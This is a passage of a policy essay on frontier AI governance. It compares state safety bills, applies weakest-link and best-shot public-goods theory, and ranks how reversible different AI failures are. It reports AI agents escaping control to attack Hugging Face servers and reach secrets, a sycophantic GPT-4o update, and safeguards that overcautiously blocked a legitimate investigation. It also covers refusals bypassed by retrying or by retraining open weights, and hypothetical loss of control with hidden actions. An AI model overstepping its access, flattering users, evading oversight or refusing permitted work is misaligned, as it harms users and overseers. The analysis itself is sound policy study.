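CSIS compared nine frameworks in detail: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine contain requirements or promises that developers will have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks.

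The more demanding provisions did worse, and only the more modest bills became law. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, often called a "kill switch", appears in none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. New York dropped its ban on risky releases, and its plan for mandatory outside evaluation met fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

CSIS takes this as a sign that states are working as laboratories of democracy. The comparison is loose, because most of the trials involved draft provisions. When a provision is dropped in negotiation, legislators learn who opposes it and sometimes why, but not whether it would have made anyone safer.

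Lobbying is hard to separate from ordinary political judgement here, since a governor may veto a bill because companies object or because he thinks they are right. SB 1047 also had critics outside the industry, and experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Companies did not get everything they wanted, since Illinois kept its audits. OpenAI now says that large developers should be independently audited every year, as part of a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. A company may accept a costly rule more readily if there is only one version to comply with.

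The people who wrote the nine frameworks were often talking to each other, so their agreement on the same four measures does not amount to nine separate judgements. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a group that helped write the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the California report. State legislators coordinated their bills. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did the same few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. CSIS calls this "coevolution" and doubts that the EU simply exported its rules. The American threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which European negotiators also consulted.

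This agreement also carries over weaknesses in the industry's own practice. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. CSIS describes the measures everyone accepts as a "minimum common denominator".

### What shared wording gains and loses

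There is still a good case for copying. When state laws match, a developer that sells in every state can write one framework, train its staff on one definition and keep one set of records. OpenAI asks for common standards so that an audit done for one jurisdiction will count in another. Uniform laws also weaken the complaint that states are creating a patchwork of rules.

Agreeing on definitions is also slow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint with the same title, compares "critical safety incident" with a similar term in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Khan thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could adopt fastest, because SB 53 and the EU Code already provide templates. A state with a small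 legislative staff can save years by borrowing one of these templates.

The usual objection to imitation is also weaker for frontier AI. Shipan and Volden worry that a small city will copy a law that suits a large city but not its own people. But developers sell the same models in Albany and Springfield, so a rule about how they test those models needs little local adjustment.

Sharing the same text is a problem when that text is wrong. CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates to count the models each threshold would cover. As of May 2026, Epoch AI had identified three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since companies often keep their computing totals private. But if the count is roughly right, the European threshold covers many more models than the one the three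 states share.

California and New York had both tried to deal with this. California's draft included the Attorney General's reports, while an early version of New York's law covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more powerful one. Neither approach was clearly right, and a company could have avoided New York's rule by using another technique. But comparing the two might have shown which worked better. Both provisions were gone before the laws were final.

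OpenAI's blueprint has a similar flaw. In June it proposed that companies report critical safety incidents involving "deployed models", which does not clearly cover models still being tested. The attack on Hugging Face the next month came out of a test, and OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring during training and testing as well. OpenAI learned from results, but it took a serious incident to prompt the change. If Congress had enacted the June wording and overridden the state laws, as OpenAI proposed, no state could have closed the gap on its own.

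States that copy a law can still learn from evidence later. Many states that rushed to follow Florida on teenage driving went on to strengthen their laws. Legislators could do the same with frontier AI, provided that the evidence arrives and they remain free to act on it. Khan warns that Congress could take away that freedom by displacing state laws before the federal standards meant to replace them exist.

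OpenAI writes that states can keep serving as "laboratories of democracy by developing harmonized frontier safety laws". Experimentation and harmonisation conflict less if states share definitions and reporting formats but impose different duties, because officials can then combine their records and compare the duties. Khan points out that existing frameworks, from the state laws to the EU Code, do not yet share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. The three states have agreed on most of the duties but have not committed to publishing comparable data.

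## Whose rules determine safety when harm crosses borders

Brandeis could defend Oklahoma's ice law partly because only Oklahomans would have suffered if it failed. Harm from frontier AI is harder to contain, because stolen model weights work in any country and a pandemic would not stop at a border. A country's safety therefore depends partly on rules that other governments write. The degree of dependence varies with the problem, because different governments' efforts can combine in several ways.

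Economists treat this as a public goods problem. A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that does not run out as more people enjoy it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and suggest that protection against the harms of advanced AI may be another. They explain that markets may supply too little of this protection because a company pays the full cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. Countries are also tempted to rely on other countries' caution.

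### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with the walls of a city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total labour. If the wall's height is uneven, the defence is only as good as its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

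In the table below, X is the safety that everyone gets, and the x's are the efforts of three jurisdictions, ranked from smallest to largest. These efforts start at 2, 6 and 10, in arbitrary units. The last two columns show what happens if the least careful jurisdiction, or the most careful one, adds 2 units.

| Form | Formula | Safety at the start | Least careful adds 2 | Most careful adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
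| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Weaker link | X = x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼x₃ | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Better shot | X = ¼x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃ | 13.5 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The "weaker link" and "better shot" rows cover the cases in between, which are probably more common than the extremes. In a correction to his article, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the cases between sum and weakest link as a weighted sum in which the smallest contribution counts most. The weights in the table are examples. Arce and Sandler's *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses weaker-link and better-shot goods and concludes that the two need different institutions. For weaker-link goods, it shows that countries can reach self-enforcing arrangements that improve on what they would get by acting separately.

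### Who holds back

The three basic forms create different incentives to free ride. When efforts add up, a country can do less and let others partly make up for it. In a best-shot problem, everyone but the leading contributor can do nothing without losing anything, so each may wait for somebody else. In a weakest-link problem, a country that does less than the others immediately lowers everyone's safety, including its own. Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods suffer least from free riding and best-shot goods suffer most. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern when people played versions of these games in sequence.

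Varian's version of the model explains why this may seem to contradict the usual fear that one careless country will endanger everyone. Let P(x) be the chance that a system works when its weakest part receives effort x. A party that gains *v* if the system works, and pays *c* for each unit of effort, wants to raise x until *v* × P′(x) = *c*, where P′(x) is the rate at which that chance rises with effort. Suppose country A would choose an effort of 10 and country B would choose 4. B stops at 4, and A stops there too because it knows any further effort would be wasted.

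The country with the least to gain, relative to its costs, therefore sets the level of safety for both. If the two countries had the same costs and benefits, they would choose the level that is best for them jointly, which is why Hirshleifer's result is optimistic. But a government that cares less about catastrophe, or hopes to gain more by racing ahead, will choose a lower level than its neighbours want. Varian also shows that adding parties with different costs makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

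Nobody knows how much care is enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and this makes cooperation harder. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty hurt groups most when the lowest contribution determined the result, because nobody could make up for one low contributor. It had no effect on contributions when efforts were added together. Non-binding pledges improved the groups' chances of reaching the threshold in both cases. That gives some support to voluntary commitments like those AI companies made in Seoul, although companies can revise their commitments, and often do.

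### One careless jurisdiction among five

A numerical example shows what this means for a government deciding where to spend its effort. Suppose five jurisdictions each host a frontier developer, and a catastrophe in any of them would harm them all. Four have good rules and a 2% chance of such a failure over the next decade. The fifth has poor rules and a 20% chance. These figures are invented. If the failures are independent, the chance that nobody fails is the product of each jurisdiction's chance of avoiding failure:

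0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74

That leaves a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe. The next table shows how different changes would affect it.

| Change | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The four careful jurisdictions halve their risk | 23% |
| The four careful jurisdictions become perfect | 20% |
| The careless jurisdiction halves its risk | 17% |
| The careless jurisdiction gets down to 2% | 10% |
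| A second careless jurisdiction joins the five | 41% |

Halving the risk in the careless jurisdiction does more good than eliminating it in the four careful ones. The legislature of a careful jurisdiction could therefore spend years perfecting its own law and barely reduce the danger to its own people.

The careful jurisdictions still add about six percentage points to the total risk, so this is not a pure weakest-link problem. When risks are small, the combined risk is close to their sum, which here is 28%. Cutting one percentage point of risk is therefore worth nearly as much in a careful jurisdiction as in the careless one. The careless jurisdiction matters more because it has much more risk to cut, and the first cuts are usually the easiest. This conclusion doesn't depend much on whether the failures are independent. The total could be from 20% to 28%, depending on how the failures coincide,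 and the careless jurisdiction would account for most of it.

### Which AI problems take which form

Theft of dangerous model weights is close to a pure weakest-link problem because thieves, unlike the accidents in the example above, choose their targets. If four developers improve their security and a fifth with an equally good model doesn't, a thief will go to the fifth. Deliberate release of dangerous weights and recklessness by a single developer create much the same problem. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, argues that even strict American rules would not stop developers in countries with looser rules from deploying systems that could affect the whole world.

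The economist Scott Barrett describes a similar problem in medicine in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If doctors in one country prescribe antibiotics carelessly, resistant strains can develop there and spread to countries where doctors are careful. Barrett uses bioterrorism to show how governments respond. A country gets only a fraction of the benefit of preventing an attack and can't rely on others to prevent one, so it is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A country that hosts no frontier developer has good reason to prepare for AI failures in the same way, by protecting its hospitals and power grid. These defences also make the problem less of a weakest-link one, because a failure abroad does less harm at home.

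Safety methods and tests are best-shot goods, because one success can serve everybody. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines mainly for Americans, according to Barrett, and health workers now use them around the world. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, developers everywhere could adopt it.

Suppose each of the five jurisdictions runs its own research programme with a 30% chance of finding the method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. One success is enough to help everyone, just as one failure was enough to harm everyone in the earlier example. The laboratory argument is strongest for problems where one jurisdiction's success helps all the others.

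The benefits of AI safety research don't always spread as easily as those of a vaccine. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make models more capable, and that others may require very capable models to work. A government may therefore hesitate to share such methods with a military rival. Countries may also free ride on each other's research. The American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute has a much smaller budget, even though most of the leading developers outside China are American. The United States may have other reasons for spending so little, but Hirshleifer's theory predicts this kind of imbalance.

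Monitoring and incident data mostly add up across regulators. Each regulator can learn from the others' records, and losing a small country's data does little harm. Climate policy is similar. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to matter much, as Anomaly (2009) observes in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's 2007 book of the same name.

Collecting routine incident data is a sum problem, but early warning of a new danger is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a single missing report can be the one that everyone needed. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in China, the authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. Barrett notes that China had no legal duty to report it, because the international health rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. California's definition of a critical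 safety incident left a similar gap when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether only a few jurisdictions matter

The weakest-link view seems to imply that every country needs good AI rules, since bad rules in any one country could undo good rules elsewhere. A common reply is that only the rules in countries with companies able to train frontier models matter. On this view, those countries are the United States, China and perhaps a few others, and the rest of the world could adopt any rules or none without affecting the risk much.

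Blomquist and colleagues describe how states can act as a "privileged group" if they gain enough from a public good to provide it whether or not others help. A great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit and still protect other countries. But the researchers warn that great powers acting separately may also race each other, which would undo some of that protection. Poorer countries that mostly use models built elsewhere would have little say in the standards.

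The reply also assumes that few companies can reach the frontier. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators have relied on this assumption, often without saying so. The European Commission, for example, can follow the most capable models partly because it knows which companies to watch. Caputo expected many more companies to produce frontier models if developers came to rely less on ever larger training runs and more on cheaper methods. He wrote in early 2025, when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs. Models have improved greatly since then, and there are still few companies at the frontier. But a company can catch up with last year's frontier by training on a better model's outputs, or by starting from weights that another company has published. The claim that only a few jurisdictions matter is therefore fairly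 safe for the newest models, but it gets weaker as a given level of danger becomes cheaper to reach.

For now, it is better to think of frontier AI as a weakest-link problem among the few jurisdictions that host leading developers than among all countries. A smaller group would also make negotiation easier. Barrett explains that a group can enforce an agreement only if its members would be willing to punish a country that breaks it. Two countries can each credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. In a larger group, a punishment severe enough to deter cheating also hurts the countries imposing it, so the threat is less believable.

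### When strict rules reach other places

A strict rule in a large market can also make people safer in places that never adopted it. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict car emissions standards, which influenced other states and the car industry. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later named the European Union's version the Brussels effect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the idea to California's laws on data privacy and AI and calls it the "Sacramento Effect".

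The effect depends on whether a company can cheaply offer different versions of a product in different places. A carmaker may find it cheaper to build one clean engine for every market than to build two kinds. Frontier developers are in a similar position when a rule concerns how they train a model or protect its weights, since they train one model for all their customers.

Rules about what users see are much easier to confine to one country, because a developer can change its filters, warnings or age checks there alone. China's rules on chatbot content have therefore had little effect on what chatbots tell people in Canada.

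When a developer can't split up a rule in this way, its effective standard is the strictest one among the markets it is unwilling to give up. Overall safety then depends on the developer with the lowest effective standard. One strict market can be enough to protect everyone from the developers that sell there, which makes the problem partly best-shot. But the weakest link may be a developer that sells in none of the strict markets, and a legislature can do little about that developer.

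Companies can also respond to a strict rule by withholding the product. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it found the regulatory environment there too unpredictable. The dispute was mostly about using personal data for training, not about catastrophic risk. Meta published the model's weights elsewhere, so Europeans lost some of the benefits without gaining protection from anybody who misused the model abroad.

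A company can also ignore the rule. Rules backed by market access work best against companies that want revenue from that market. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main model, and the order could not undo that.

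Relocating seems to be the least useful response, since laws like New York's apply to any large developer that sells in the state. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Relocating would be more attractive if a state regulated only training within its borders, because a developer can rent data centres elsewhere.

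When strict rules spread across jurisdictions, researchers have no group under a laxer rule for comparison, which makes it harder to learn from different rules. The Cato Institute complains that this spillover harms smaller states with other preferences, because companies will tailor their products to the most populous states.

### What to vary and what to hold in common

Best-shot problems are the most suitable for experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office could try different ways of testing models, and governments could fund rival approaches to making them safe. Each sponsor would risk its own money on a method that could help everyone if it worked. The sponsors wouldn't need a common minimum, but they would need to publish their results. Where no single government would gain enough to pay for a project alone, several can share the cost, as European countries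 did for the physics laboratory CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a similar joint project on AI safety, but warns that it would have to overcome problems of efficiency and of access to the companies' models.

For problems where efforts add up, even a small jurisdiction can help. A state with no AI developers could collect reports of AI failures from its hospitals, as long as it used the same reporting format as other states.

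Weakest-link problems call for a common minimum, with jurisdictions free to experiment above it. Illinois's audits are an experiment of this kind, because they add a duty without removing any protection that other states rely on. A state that dropped all security requirements for model weights, to see whether developers would protect them anyway, would expose everyone else to the risk. The minimum could cover protection against theft, tests for the most dangerous abilities, and prompt reports when a developer loses control of a model or its weights. It would have to set the level of protection, which SB 53 leaves to each developer.

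Varian's model suggests setting that level where the benefit of a little more effort to both countries equals the cost to both. In the example of countries A and B, this level, which is best for the two together, lies between 4, which B would choose, and 10, which A would choose. A court could bring about this level of effort by fining any party that fell below it if the system then failed. Making everyone pay for every failure would not work in general, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to take care.

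Court judgments after the event work poorly for catastrophes whose damages no company could pay, and few courts can enforce a judgment against a developer in another country. But the same level of care can be required before anything goes wrong. Since B would be doing more than it wanted, A might have to help with the cost, for example by sharing security techniques.

It would be difficult for countries to agree on a minimum set of common rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* casts doubt on whether anyone could establish reliable standards while AI is advancing so quickly, or persuade countries to adopt them without more agreement about the risks. A mistake in a common rule would also affect every country that adopted it, which is a good reason to keep the set small.

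Countries that do agree could use their markets to bring in the others. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required only 38 wealthy countries to cut emissions, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly doubts that their design fully explains the treaties' different results, because the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Safety measures that cost developers little would be easier to spread this way than measures that slow them down.

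The equivalent for AI would be to let foreign developers sell in the participating countries only if they met the minimum standard. This could work well against a company that needs American or European customers, but it would have much less effect on one that earned its money at home or published its weights for free. Only the government of the country where such a company operates could reliably stop it, so an agreement that left out a country with a leading developer would leave the weakest link untouched. Barrett's book puts agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate category, "mutual restraint". An agreement between the United States and China not to allow the release of certain dangerous weights would belong in that category, and each country would have to be able to check that the other was complying.

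## Which AI failures can be undone

A treaty against publishing dangerous model weights would be hard to negotiate, and verifying compliance would be even harder. It is worth attempting only if publication does harm that governments can't repair. Many AI failures can be undone. For example, a developer can withdraw a bad update within days, but a new disease might circulate permanently.

### Three meanings of irreversible

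The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can turn back time. The word "irreversible" is useful only if it separates some losses from others, and people use it in at least three ways.

The strictest meaning of "irreversible" covers only losses that no action could reverse, such as a death. A looser meaning also covers losses that somebody could reverse in principle, but only at a cost nobody could bear. For example, carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Machines can remove it, but so slowly and expensively that most of it will remain. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) uses a looser meaning like this, which includes losses that people can do something about, but not enough.

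People also call a situation irreversible when it is merely hard to change because habits and interests have formed around it. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, though this took four years of preparation and new road signs across the country.

A failure is irreversible only if its losses are impossible or unaffordable to undo, but one that is merely awkward to undo this year may be unaffordable to undo in thirty years. Sweden, for example, had good reason to switch to driving on the right before it had even more cars.

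Irreversible harm is different from catastrophic harm, and Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a separate principle for each. Under the first, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some losses now to keep the option of preventing it later. Under the second, they should take special precautions when the worst case is catastrophic. Demolishing a historic house is irreversible but hardly catastrophic, while a banking collapse can be catastrophic even though economies recover from it. Frontier AI is worrying because some of its possible failures would be both irreversible and catastrophic.

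The extreme case is an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as one that threatens the entire future of humanity. He has long argued that people can't manage such risks by trial and error. They learned to cope with fires, epidemics and volcanoes by living through many of them, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that ended human civilisation. Existential risks are a narrower category than irreversible failures. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be irreversible for them and their families, but the survivors could still change the law.

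### Eight kinds of failure

How reversible a failure is depends on how soon somebody notices it, who can reverse it, how long that takes and what damage remains. The table lists failures roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. It does not rank them by harm, since a published model may hurt nobody. The entries for the last three failures are the least certain, because none of them has yet happened through AI.

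| Failure | How soon people notice | Who can reverse it | How long that takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a hosted model | Hours to weeks | The developer | Hours to days | Effects of decisions based on bad answers |
| Cyberattack | Minutes to months | The victims, with outside help | Days to months | Stolen data, lost money, sometimes deaths |
| Agents running outside their developer's control | Hours to months | The developer and whoever owns the machines | Days to weeks, if somebody can switch the machines off | Exposed secrets, possibly copies of the agents |
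| Theft of weights | Days to never | The police, if they reach the thief before the copy spreads | Usually never | A working model in unknown hands |
| Publication of weights | At once, though dangerous uses may emerge later | Nobody | Never | Copies around the world |
| Engineered pathogen | Days to weeks after the first cases | Health agencies in many countries | Months to decades, or never | Deaths, perhaps a permanent new disease |
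| Entrenched concentration of power | Years, and people may dispute it | Citizens, officials or soldiers who can still refuse to cooperate | Decades, or never | Lost freedoms and weakened institutions |
| Permanent loss of human control | Possibly too late | Nobody | Never | Whatever the AI systems leave |

OpenAI had a failure of the first kind in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company released the update on a Friday and began restoring the earlier version the following Monday. Users got the old model back without doing anything, because it ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Anyone who had quit a job that weekend with the model's encouragement would still have had to deal with the consequences.

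Recovering from a cyberattack takes more work. In 2017 malware called NotPetya wiped computers at the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It could do this partly because a power cut had disconnected a server in Ghana before the attack, preserving the only surviving copy of data the company needed to rebuild its network. An attack that destroyed every backup, or hit the power grid and the firms that repair it, would take far longer to reverse.

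An AI agent's escape from its developer's control can still be undone as long as the agent depends on machines that somebody can switch off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The companies could shut down the agents and change the passwords. But if an agent copied its own model's weights to computers elsewhere, the developer would have the same problem as after a theft, and the stolen model would already be running.

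### Why nobody can recall model weights

A model's weights are numbers stored in a very large file. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be downloaded in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Every copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer.

A developer that keeps its weights private keeps several ways to correct a mistake. It can watch for misuse, strengthen its safeguards, choose its customers and withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer that publishes its weights gives up all of these options permanently, as Britain's AI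 Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish its weights, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. Retraining isn't always necessary. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

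Taking a model's weights off a website doesn't help much once people have copied them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation. A government could make possession a crime, which would stop honest companies but have little effect on criminals or foreign intelligence services.

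Governments may still be able to limit how people use a published model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing power looks like one, because the largest models need expensive chips to run. But this barrier shrinks quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip caught up with the frontier within a year, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

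Theft puts the weights in fewer hands, but the developer may not know whose. In October 2026 criminals twice broke into systems used by Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers reached billing information, passwords and other credentials, and AI-related data. The data included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers, 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Fireworks detected the second intrusion within a day and cancelled the stolen credentials, but it cannot recall copied files. The unfinished models were probably far from the frontier, so the harm may be small, but the theft of a frontier developer's best model would be just as permanent.

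### What a published model adds

Publishing a model is permanent, but it may do no lasting harm. LLaMA has been freely available since 2023 and is now far weaker than many other models that anyone can use. The harm depends on what people can do with the published model that they couldn't already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. Researchers call this difference marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the research at that time was too limited to say how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

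The first published model with a dangerous ability can add a lot of risk, but by the tenth, the added risk is small. How much the first one adds depends partly on how long closed models have had the ability. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

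The gap in hacking ability is probably wider, although AISI found it had shrunk. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next version. The two groups use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has grown again.

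These lags may not last. AISI warned that they don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that the two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

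If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, a dangerous hacking ability that appears in a closed model in April will appear in a downloadable one between August and November. Defenders have until then to find and fix the weaknesses that the new models can exploit. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

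Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but a rule based on it would work poorly if each release became part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a law allowed any publication that added no more than 5% to what attackers could already do. Twenty releases that each added 5% would all be allowed, and together they would multiply attackers' abilities by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The law could avoid this by comparing every release with what attackers could do on one fixed date. It should also account for safeguards, because criminals can use an ability less easily when they have to trick a closely monitored model than when they have their own copy of the model.

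### Pathogens, power and loss of control

A small difference in timing can greatly affect whether an outbreak can be contained. Health workers contained SARS in 2003, within months of the world learning about it, and the virus stopped spreading among people. COVID-19 spread too widely to contain and still circulates, though vaccines have made it less deadly. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, and the final campaign took about ten years. A pathogen engineered with an AI model's help could be contained or keep circulating, but any deaths it caused would be permanent.

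A concentration of power is harder to place on the scale, because people may not agree that it has happened. Dictatorships have often ended because rulers depend on people who can refuse to obey them. Portugal's lasted almost half a century, until army officers overthrew it in 1974. If AI systems did most of the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would need far less cooperation, and such a revolt might become impossible. At first the concentration of power would be irreversible only in the weakest sense, since voters and courts could still undo it. It could then become permanent gradually, without any single event alarming enough to make a legislature act.

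Permanent loss of human control means AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can correct them or switch them off. It is irreversible by definition, but people disagree about how likely it is and whether there would be warning. A brief loss of control, like the one in July, may be such a warning. However, officials might not be able to tell at the time whether the loss was brief or permanent, especially if the systems were hiding their actions.

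### The case for resilience

Some researchers think the bottom of the table gets too much attention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society. In their view, a new model has limited effects until organisations rebuild their work around it, which happens slowly. They therefore expect most harms to build up gradually enough for people to notice and respond.

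Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing society to withstand AI failures and recover from them, which they call resilience, rather than keeping powerful AI in a few hands. One reason is that a request to a model often doesn't show who is making it or why. A request for a polite email to a customer could come from a shop or a fraudster, so it makes more sense to stop the fraud with email filters and bank checks, which also work against fraud committed without AI. They also argue that restrictions on who may have powerful models are hard to enforce and make society depend on a few companies, with no other defences in place if one of them fails.

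The July attack gave some support to the case for open models. According to CBS News, safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged Hugging Face's investigation of it as an attack and blocked the work, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in a public letter that open models "broaden defensive capability" and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Restrictions also have harms that are easy to overlook. An unpublished model can't help a small hospital that lacks the money for a commercial service, and people go on dying from hazards that better tools might have reduced.

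This view seems right about the first two failures in the table, and about most of the open models published so far. Its weakness is the assumption that slow adoption means slow harm. A bank may need years to reorganise its work around a new model, but an attacker with nothing to reorganise can use it the same day. The July attack came out of a test and didn't depend on customers adopting anything.

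Defenders are also often slower than attackers. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even well-run software projects may struggle to update users in time. In a test that Epoch AI reported in October, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers may be able to deliver updates faster, but many hospitals run equipment that nobody updates.

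Resilience helps least against failures that leave people little to recover with. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the most extreme scenarios as speculative, and think that under such uncertainty governments should prefer measures that would help in many possible futures. This is a good reason to build resilience, which countries will need anyway because one careless developer is enough to spread a dangerous model. It is a weaker argument against restricting publication, because the two policies can support each other. If a developer held back a model's weights for a year, hospitals and software companies would have that year to prepare. The main disagreement is about models so dangerous that no realistic preparation would be enough. Nobody has shown that such a model exists yet, but publishing a model to find out could cause irreversible harm.

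### How long it takes to withdraw a law

Strict rules can also be hard to undo, because auditors earn their living from them and officials build careers on enforcing them. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in January 1920 and did not lift the ban until December 1933, long after its problems were obvious. Lawmakers can sometimes act faster, as when a delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk duties went from proposal to law in eight months.

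A bad law may last for months or for more than a decade, while a leaked model spreads within hours and cannot be recalled. If a state bans the publication of a model's weights and later lifts the ban, the developer still has the weights and can publish them the next day. But a state that regrets allowing publication can only restrict the next model.

Strict rules can also be hard to reverse. A law that let only two or three companies hold powerful models could help them gain the kind of entrenched power listed near the bottom of the table. Legislators could then repeal the law only if they were willing and able to stand up to those companies. Banning the publication only of models above a specific danger threshold carries less of this risk than requiring a licence for all AI development, because competitors could still build and publish everything below the threshold.

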